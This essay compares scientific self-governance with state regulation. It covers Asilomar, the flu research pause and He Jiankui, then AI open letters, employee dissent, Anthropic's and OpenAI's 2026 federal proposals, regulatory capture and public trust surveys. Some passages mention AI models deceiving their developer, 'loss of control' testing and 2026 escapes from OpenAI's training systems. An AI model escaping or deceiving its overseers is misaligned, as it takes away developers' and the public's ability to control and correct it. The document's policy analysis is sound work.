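In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and called Berg to object. After consulting colleagues, Berg dropped that part of the work. By 1973 researchers had much easier ways to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, and people at a scientific meeting asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers.

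Berg led the resulting committee. In July 1974 it asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, one that could spread antibiotic resistance or toxins to new bacteria and one that involved DNA from animal viruses. Its members included leading researchers in the field, and they were giving up experiments of their own.

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the arguments day by day. After the meeting, its author, Donald Fredrickson, became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, and issued its rules on recombinant DNA. James Watson, who had helped to call the moratorium, wanted to end it without the strict categories a working group had proposed.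 On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they might have to pay damages for accidents and that even the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories. This made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement themselves. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, and the next day only four or five people voted against it, one of them complaining that he had not seen the final wording.

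Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that nobody could yet estimate the risks accurately. They proposed matching the strength of the precautions to the best available guess about the danger.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard and expect it to be very small | Ordinary clinical laboratory practice, such as wearing lab coats and not eating |
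| Low | The work creates new kinds of organism, but the evidence suggests they are no more dangerous | Restricted access and safety cabinets for work that produces fine spray |
| Moderate | The work could well produce something that causes disease or disrupts ecosystems | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, and microbes that multiply poorly outside it |
| High | An escape could do severe harm | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, and rigorously tested microbes |

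Scientists were to defer experiments that were too dangerous for any of these levels, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and with genes for toxins. Everything else could go ahead. The precautions would be strictest at first, and scientists would revise them as they learned more. Weakened microbes were especially useful because they offered some protection even if someone made a mistake. AI companies have since borrowed the approach. Anthropic, for example, modelled the levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy on laboratory biosafety levels.

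The NIH's advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended, and the agency issued full guidelines in June 1976. The rules changed with the evidence, as the scientists had intended. By 1978 officials considered the first version needlessly strict, and they relaxed it several times over the next four years.

Asilomar is the best precedent for scientific self-governance because researchers identified a possible danger before anyone was hurt, stopped work they wanted to do, and agreed on rules that governments could use. But the pause lasted only about seven months and the feared disasters never happened, so the case cannot show whether scientists would have stopped valuable but truly dangerous work for years. Fredrickson warned against judging the participants in hindsight.

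The field was also unusually small. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public in *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" did such work in 1975. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and Imperiale no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how science proceeds.

### What the scientists left off the agenda

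Berg chose the participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists. On the third morning, a group called Science for the People circulated a letter arguing that biologists could not wisely regulate the technology alone and that the public should take part. Several of the people who wrote it were biologists. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons, was not at Asilomar. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in *Spineless again*, a newsletter from the campaign group Biosafety Now, believes that Berg and the other organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because they wanted to support an existing decision to have the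 NIH develop voluntary controls.

A narrower agenda made agreement easier at the Asilomar conference. The participants had three and a half days, and they knew how to discuss whether a microbe could survive outside a laboratory. States were already dealing with weapons through the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the two events, one organised by individual scientists and the other by states. Neither group had a way to stop a government that wanted to cheat. The treaty had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

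Some members of the research community had commercial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). One of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, spoke at Asilomar and co-founded Genentech the year after the meeting. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control how people used the technology. Yi doubts this because a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that had come out of Asilomar in the race to clone the insulin gene.

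### Why the rules did not bind companies

The NIH could attach conditions to its money but had no general power over laboratories. So the guidelines covered only research at the agency's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, as NIH (1976) announced on the day they came out. Other federal agencies soon required the same of researchers they funded. A company that took no federal money risked only its reputation by ignoring the guidelines.

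Most companies chose to follow the guidelines, according to Judith Johnson (1982) in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. Several bills would have gone further, from licensing laboratories to imposing a complete moratorium. Two got through committee in 1977 and 1978, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Congress also did not act on a later bill that would only have required privately funded laboratories to tell the government what they were doing. In 1981 two scientists proposed making the guidelines voluntary for everyone. The advisory committee, which by then included people from outside biology, eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

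Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a condition on research grants would affect university laboratories but not the most capable models.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, restricted genetic research when Congress would not. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory there for riskier genetic research. Some Harvard biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed the university, warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by four months.

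The council also appointed seven residents to study the question, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. They unanimously recommended that the research continue under rules adapted from the NIH guidelines. In February 1977 the council made their proposals law and rejected Vellucci's amendment to ban the work, Joseph Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

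When the council extended its rules in 1981, Councillor Saundra Graham said that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The city later set stricter requirements for companies than it had for universities. Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1983, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks clear local rules helped attract them.

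This episode is evidence that non-specialists can make sensible decisions about specialist work. The residents did not design the safety levels and depended on scientists for evidence, but they were able to decide whether their neighbours should accept the remaining risk. They also gave the rules a legitimacy that an invitation-only conference could not.

### The influenza pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams said the work would help countries watch for dangerous changes in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would use the published methods to start a pandemic. In December an American government advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details.

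The following month, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on this kind of work. They later extended it to about a year, ending in January 2013. During that time the advisory board changed its mind and supported publishing revised versions of both papers, which appeared in 2012.

The pause held because, as in 1974, the researchers who announced it were the ones doing the work. They also had the most to gain from ending it, and they used the time partly to explain the benefits of their research. They declared the pause over in countries that had decided on conditions for the work, and asked researchers elsewhere, including those with American funding, to wait until their governments had done the same. But scientists continued to disagree, and in October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain studies that might make flu viruses or two related groups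 of coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the halt in December 2017, when it introduced a system for reviewing such proposals. Here too, the government relied on its power over grants, which gave it little control over privately funded work.

### He Jiankui and the limits of professional norms

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Such changes can pass to later generations. The professional norm was already clear, because in 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing had said that it would be irresponsible to make such changes until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

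Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and more than 100 in China signed a letter calling it crazy. He Jiankui's university dismissed him. But the norm had failed to prevent the births, even though several scientists abroad had known something of the plan. Some had advised against it, but none had gone public. Peer pressure works only if colleagues are willing to report one another, and these scientists had no clear duty to do so and no obvious authority to tell.

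In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China's existing rules prohibited the experiment but had no suitable criminal penalty. The country amended its criminal law in 2020 to cover the implantation of gene-edited embryos. After his release in 2022, He set up another laboratory and looked for new funding, despite having lost the respect of his profession.

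In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists called for countries to adopt a moratorium on editing genes that children would inherit. One of them was Paul Berg, who had organised a voluntary pause in 1974 and was now asking governments to make commitments of their own.

### AI researchers' principles and open letters

AI researchers consciously followed the biologists' example. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers, executives and others to Asilomar to discuss the future of AI. They produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants who voted on it. One was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that AI systems that could improve themselves should be subject to strict controls. Over a thousand researchers signed the principles, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and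 Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

The AI principles had little in common with the 1975 statement except the place where they were written. Berg and his colleagues had told biologists which precautions a particular experiment needed, and a funder was ready to enforce them. The AI principles had no levels of risk, no list of experiments to avoid and no funder ready to enforce them, so a developer could endorse the principle on corner-cutting and still decide for itself what counted as cutting corners.

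The institute's letter of March 2023 was more specific, asking for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk were among the first to sign. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. No government did, and within months Musk had announced a new AI company, xAI.

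Besides the competition that Felstead blames, the letter had a weakness that the 1974 appeal did not. Most of the people who signed it in 2023 had no frontier model to stop training, so they were asking others to make the sacrifice, whereas the members of Berg's committee gave up experiments they could have done themselves.

Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a statement, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. It was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement brought the danger to politicians' attention but included no specific request, and all three companies kept building more capable models.

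Later appeals have increasingly called for government action. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton, Bengio and some employees of leading AI companies, urged states to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that no AI system or user may cross. The following month the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed, but the heads of the three leading companies did not. By early December 2026, neither such a ban nor a binding agreement on red lines was in force.

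When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he too wanted the government to help, by granting antitrust permission. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and worked as an AI researcher before founding Anthropic, so he could have been speaking for his field, his company or both.

### Whether company scientists can act independently

Polanyi thought scientists needed "a secluded place among like-minded colleagues", and had universities in mind. Stanford University's AI Index attributed nearly 90% of notable new AI models in 2024 to industry. Academics can study published models, but they rarely have enough computing power to train a frontier model, and companies control access to unreleased ones. Company scientists often own shares in their employer, so they may lose money if it slows down.

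Secrecy is a further obstacle. The physicists of 1939 struggled to keep quiet because their careers depended on publishing. AI companies now keep many of their training methods secret from competitors. This may slow the spread of dangerous knowledge, but it also prevents researchers elsewhere from doing the checking on which Polanyi's system of mutual judgement depends. Losing standing among other scientists also matters less to a researcher whose employer values work that outsiders cannot see than it does to an academic.

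A common argument is that employees have power because companies need their skills. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but Google remained free to withdraw its promise.

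OpenAI's staff showed even greater power in November 2023. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. If that many staff at a frontier developer threatened to leave over an unsafe model, they could probably stop it. But in this case they overruled a board whose legal duty was to humanity rather than to investors, and many of them expected to sell shares in a deal that Altman's dismissal had put at risk. The episode therefore doesn't show that staff would act together for the sake of safety.

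Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. After press reports, the company dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements. In June, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and six who remained anonymous, published an appeal for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. The signatories asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who went public after other routes had failed. California has since given legal protection to some AI company employees who raise concerns.

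Resignation draws attention to a danger, as Jacob Coxon's did in 2026, but one departure seldom stops a project. A company can usually replace one researcher, and if the most worried people leave, those who remain may be less likely to object next time. Someone who resigns also loses access to new test results and internal discussions, and because the field moves fast, what they know is soon out of date. Employees who stay can refuse particular tasks or report what they see, but they need someone outside the company with the power to act on their reports.

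## The case for regulation by the state

A government agency or a court is usually the outside body with the power to act on an employee's warning. Supporters of state regulation argue that only governments can make an unwilling company comply. They also argue that a democratic government has a better claim than any company or scientific society to decide how much danger the public should face.

### The argument from legitimacy

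The claim about who has the right to decide rests on four premises:

1. AI imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them.
2. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a choice about values.
3. Such choices should belong to a body that answers to the people affected.
4. Democratic states come closest to being such a body.

If the premises hold, democratic states should set the limits on risk. They could still leave the technical standards and the testing to others.

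Customers accept some risks when they agree to a chatbot's terms of service, but AI can also harm people who never agreed to any, such as someone who catches a disease that a customer designed with the chatbot's help. When the possible harm is severe, this lack of consent is a reason not to let developers decide alone which risks are acceptable. It doesn't give each person a veto over AI, because almost every activity puts strangers at some risk. Nobody could drive if drivers needed the consent of everyone they might hit, so societies decide together on speed limits and driving tests.

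Acceptable risk is a question of values. Suppose testers agree on all the facts about a new model. It would speed up medical research enough to save 2,000 lives a year, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use it to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 lives a year, so releasing the model would save a net 1,000 lives a year on average. Someone who cares only about the average would release it, while someone who would give up some benefits to avoid a catastrophe would not, and no further test could show which of them is right. Wong adds in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that governments have left words such as "fair" and "responsible" poorly defined, which lets companies supply their own meanings.

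Critics of the third premise can reply that people often trust experts to decide for them, as patients trust surgeons. But a patient can refuse an operation, whereas nobody can opt out of a pandemic. Company directors answer mainly to shareholders, and scientists to their colleagues. Decision-makers who answer to the people at risk have a reason to count everyone's losses, and the public can replace them after a bad decision.

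Democratic states meet this standard imperfectly. Voters can remove legislators, and many democracies make agencies publish draft rules, consider comments and defend their decisions in court. Wong argues that lawmaking is slow partly because of this oversight, so companies gain some of their speed by leaving people out. A company could convene a panel of citizens, but it could also ignore their advice. The seven residents who studied genetic research in Cambridge had more influence because an elected council had appointed them and could make their proposals law.

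Some developers accept the argument for state regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's plan for a federal law, says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

### Why enforcement needs the state

Companies cannot opt out of the law as they can leave an industry body that fines them. Agencies can demand internal records, and courts can punish executives who lie about them. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* warns that without uniform, enforceable standards, some companies will cut corners and leave the rest of society to deal with the consequences.

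The five-firm example shows how much enforcement a rule needs. A firm that adopts the pathogen safeguards alone loses 10. Suppose that a state makes the safeguards compulsory, catches a firm that ignores the rule with probability p, and fines it F. Complying is then in the firm's interest if

p × F > 10.

Suppose a firm gains 10 units of money by breaking a rule. If inspectors catch half of all violators, a fine of just over 20 is enough to deter it. If they catch one in ten, the fine must exceed 100, which may be more than the firm can pay. A regulator therefore needs the power to inspect, which raises the chance of catching violators, and the power to stop a product when its maker can't pay a fine large enough to deter it.

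In a paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Koonin objects that no single jurisdiction can limit AI's capabilities, because the knowledge is public and anyone can buy computing power. Koonin thinks that people who want to "regulate AI" confuse controlling how people use it, which is feasible, with controlling its development, which is much harder.

One country's laws have limited reach over developers abroad, but they are still useful. The United States can order a company on its territory to stop a training run, and a handful of mostly American companies currently make the most capable models. This power will shrink if foreign developers catch up or training becomes cheaper. Private rules are weaker because both foreign and American companies can ignore them.

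### Hard cases for the legitimacy argument

The case for state regulation is weaker in countries where the public cannot check the government, even if enforcement there is stronger. An undemocratic state may be able to close a laboratory quickly, but the people at risk cannot vote out the officials who decide whether to do so. Its rules could still protect people everywhere, for example if China's government stopped a developer from releasing a model that helps people make pathogens. Outsiders can welcome such a rule for its effects without accepting that the government had a right to decide for its citizens.

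Democracies, too, are not accountable to the foreigners their AI could harm. A disaster involving an American model could kill people in Kenya, who cannot vote for Congress. The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* reports that fewer than four in ten respondents worldwide thought the United States could regulate AI effectively, although majorities in Kenya, India, Nigeria and Israel did. Only about a quarter trusted China to do so. Most people surveyed trusted their own government, according to Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds*.

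An American regulator therefore has a weak claim to decide for Kenyans, but an American company has no better one. Kenya's government can ban a product within its borders, which helps against a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but not against a disease that someone created abroad. For dangers of that kind, the legitimacy argument supports agreements between states rather than national regulation alone.

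A democratic majority may also be badly informed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and compared their answers with surveys of the British public from the year before. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about the benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public.

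This is some evidence that ordinary people can identify the main harms, but not that they can judge how likely each one is. Only about 5% of the researchers invited completed the survey. Experts may not agree with frontier developers either. Only 3% of the researchers named risks to humanity's existence as their greatest worry. In 2024, researchers would not have voted to make preventing catastrophe the top priority, though many may have changed their minds since the break-ins of 2026.

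Representative government reduces the problem because voters don't have to judge each model themselves. They can elect people who hire experts and hear evidence. But if most voters wrongly dismiss a danger, politicians have little reason to act on it. A well-informed minority then has to persuade the others, since under the legitimacy argument it has no right to overrule them. Researchers may find persuasion difficult if they see public concern mainly as ignorance. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) found that this attitude was common in the same survey.

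### Anthropic's plan to let government block models

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and medicines.

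The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The new proposal's computing threshold is a tenth of California's. When Anthropic endorsed the California law, it called the higher threshold an acceptable start but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Under the proposal, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and lawmakers might later replace the computing threshold with a test of capability.

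Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen any of the other three. They would have to publish a summary of the results and, at least every six months, a report on the remaining risks. They would also have to tell the government about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Loss of control would count as such an incident only if it killed or injured someone, although another clause covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore go unreported.

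An independent evaluator would examine each developer's most capable models, read its full risk report and publish a review. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Anthropic admits that few organisations can do this work yet, and suggests public or pooled funding to help more get started.

The agency could act against a developer on any of four grounds:

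- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

Possible penalties include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases, the developer would have to restrict a model already in use. In his essay, Amodei plainly asks for a power to block dangerous models, but the framework presents a set of options under which governments could begin with something milder.

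Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent favouritism. The agency might have to persuade a court before imposing any penalty, with temporary orders available in emergencies. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could ask a judge for a quick review. The agency could also be allowed to act only on the four grounds, not on its own opinion of a model's risk.

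That last restriction would make arbitrary decisions harder, but it would also give the evaluators great power. If an evaluator missed a danger, the agency could not step in based on its own tests. Government testers could eventually take over the evaluator's job, which would partly solve this problem. The proposed power to block also covers only a model's release, not its training, so it would not have prevented the 2026 escapes from OpenAI's training systems.

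### How OpenAI's plan differs

OpenAI published its plan on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic's. OpenAI's plan would build on the three state laws and expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. Developers would also hire outside auditors every year, protect whistleblowers and face penalties for breaking the reporting rules.

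| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | A set computing threshold, plus high revenue or spending | Makers of the most capable models; threshold left open |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators, at regular intervals | CAISI before release, plus periodic private assessments |
| Power to block a release | Yes, on listed grounds | No; CAISI recommends changes |
| If the evaluation is not finished | The agency can penalise the developer | The developer can release the model if CAISI misses its deadline |
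| State laws | Congress should override them only with an equally strong federal regime | Congress should override those on the same risks once the federal system is in place |

In 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license powerful AI projects and "could take that license away" (quoted in Wheeler, 2023, *The three challenges of AI regulation*). OpenAI's 2026 plan does not include licensing. The change need not be cynical, since some supporters of regulation also dislike licensing. Wheeler (2024), in *Licensing AI is not the answer*, calls it impractical and bad for competition, but still wants enforceable standards and a dedicated regulator.

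*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan of the same title, shows how much the plan depends on CAISI's resources. If CAISI is short of staff, a company can wait for the deadline to pass and release its model. Developers would also have to report on loss of control and on how much AI is speeding up its own development, but there is no agreed way to measure either. Khan also worries that Congress could override state laws in a day, while the federal system could take years to build, and that neither would protect the public in the meantime.

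Khan suggests that government could test the models itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. It would still need access to the models and people who know how to test them. Anthropic's plan also needs skilled evaluators, but if they were in short supply, a developer without a proper evaluation could face a penalty. Delay would therefore hurt the developer, whereas under OpenAI's plan the public would bear the risk.

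### Why companies ask for regulation

A developer can sincerely want regulation because it fears the technology and does not want to lose business by being careful alone. A law that binds its rivals removes that disadvantage, and companies that obey it need not worry about antitrust lawsuits. Anthropic's framework would expose Anthropic itself to fines that rise with its worldwide revenue.

Sceptics suspect that large developers support regulation to shut out smaller ones. A law that cost $10 million a year to comply with would take 2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds partly address this concern by exempting most start-ups. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, an earlier proposal, suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, a fifth of the 2026 figure, and invited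 start-ups to comment.

The thresholds do not help a start-up that grows large enough to compete at the frontier. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" at that point. The burden depends largely on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays for the tests. A developer can also gain from rules that match what it already does. Anthropic has promised regular risk reports, so requiring every developer to publish them would add little work for Anthropic and more for its less careful rivals, though the rule might still be worth having.

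Companies may also want to replace strict rules with mild ones. OpenAI's wish to override state laws fits this suspicion better than the accusation that it wants to crush start-ups, since a regulator that cannot block a release would do little to keep anyone out of the market. Both companies also concentrate on catastrophic risks. Khan thinks this focus is defensible, because those risks carry the greatest harm, but also convenient, because it leaves out the privacy, fraud and discrimination rules that cost companies money every day.

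A company's motives are hard to prove and may be mixed. Lawmakers can judge a proposal by asking who would pay, who could stop a dangerous release, and which existing protections would disappear.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, using the state's power to exclude competitors, keep prices high or win subsidies. They succeed because a few companies share the gains while the losses are spread across many people. If a rule moves $300 million from 100 million customers to three companies, each company gains $100 million and will lobby hard for it, while each customer loses $3 and may never notice.

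Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because lorries competed with them, while farmers who owned lorries wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states where farms had more lorries and where rail freight travelled longer distances, which made road competition less of a threat to railways. Stigler concluded that the strength of each side's interests helped to explain the limits.

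Capture is likely in AI because developers are few, rich and better informed than their regulators. The 350 experts surveyed on the future of AI by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, named capture as one of their main concerns. Three-quarters expected companies and other non-state groups to gain leverage over the state. These are forecasts, but the record of US state legislation also gives some grounds for concern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of AI bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

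Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn against calling every result that an industry likes "capture". In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask for evidence of what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and worked for this shift. The CSIS finding does not meet that standard. Legislators may have copied existing practices because they knew companies could carry them out, and even a modest law can make a voluntary promise harder to break. To show capture, an investigator would need to find, for example, that lobbyists removed a safeguard the legislature's own experts had thought necessary.

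Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which makes regulation worse for the public than none at all, from weak capture, which reduces its benefits without eliminating them. Only strong capture is a reason to abolish a regulator. A weakly captured AI agency might accept easy tests but still force companies to report thefts of model weights, which would be better than leaving them to decide for themselves.

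Their book discusses several defences, including officials who represent consumers, review by a separate part of government, and advice from experts with different backgrounds. In AI, a regulator could pay its testers out of public or pooled funds and make staff wait before taking jobs with developers. Khan recommends that regulators consult openly whenever they change binding rules, and that they receive a confidential, unredacted copy of each company's safety report so they can see what the company has left out. None of this helps much if the agency cannot hire people who understand the reports, because it must then rely on the companies to explain them.

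### Using control of AI for political ends

A regulator that serves the president can be as harmful as one that serves industry. A government with the power to block models could approve its supporters' products first, delay its critics', or demand that a chatbot give more flattering answers about its leaders. It might also unofficially require companies to give the police or army access before it approves their models.

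Amodei fears that AI could become the ultimate tool of autocracy. Governments could use it to work out intimate details of every citizen's life from data already on sale, and their automated weapons might carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. A regulator's powers could make these dangers worse by giving officials leverage over the companies that supply the AI. Amodei concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control, and that each needs checks on its power.

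In June 2026, Anthropic was asking for a law that would let officials block models, even while it fought the Trump administration's restrictions on its products in court, according to Parameter's *Anthropic CEO warns AI threatens global security like nuclear arms*.

Opponents of a new regulator can argue that such conflicts are a reason not to give officials more power, but officials can already act without a specialised AI statute, as they did in the June export-control order against Anthropic. A law that listed the permitted grounds for action, required published reasons and allowed a quick appeal might make decisions less arbitrary, but only if it also limited the use of older powers. Otherwise, a president who lost in court under the new law could try again under export controls.

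Amodei also suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. That could help a small developer whose lawyers must answer thousands of pages of AI-written evidence. It would help a company less if its case depended on classified information.

Stronger protection against government abuse usually slows action against danger. A judge may need weeks to understand the evidence about a model that could help criminals tomorrow. Anthropic's compromise would allow temporary orders that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. This works if a company can later make up for lost sales and if judges are independent enough to rule against the government. A power to block AI is much more dangerous in countries where judges lack that independence.

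### Whom people trust to govern AI

Americans want more regulation but doubt that their government can provide it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. Sixty-seven percent had "not too much" or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

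These answers partly reflect who is in power. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Democrats who doubted the government rose from 54% to 74% between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from Biden to Trump. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. A regulator that seems to be controlled by the president may therefore lose the trust of about half the country whenever the presidency changes party. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in an October poll for Harvard wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI.

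Many people prefer a body outside both government and industry. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first, with 48%, followed by a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of these. In the same poll, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

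The proposal to have "independent experts" govern AI is attractive partly because it leaves open the difficult questions of who would appoint the experts, pay them and enforce their decisions. Someone has to do these things, and if government does them, the result is a public agency or a form of co-governance.

Survey answers about who should control AI depend on the question asked. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. The question was about running AI systems rather than regulating them, so the result is weak evidence about who should inspect OpenAI or Anthropic.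 Respondents agreed more about oversight, and 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10.

Trust in companies depends on how pollsters word the question. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 61% of Americans trust technology companies to govern AI, compared with 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. But when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about the leaders of AI companies in September, 74% had little or no trust in them. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed the developers down.

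About three in five people in Britain support stricter government regulation of AI testing, while only about a quarter favour industry self-regulation, according to YouGov. UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* reports that 88% of respondents in another British survey thought it important that government or regulators could stop an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

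In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American experts who had recently written papers for or spoken at AI conferences, using the same wording as in its survey of the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 AI researchers, found high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries.

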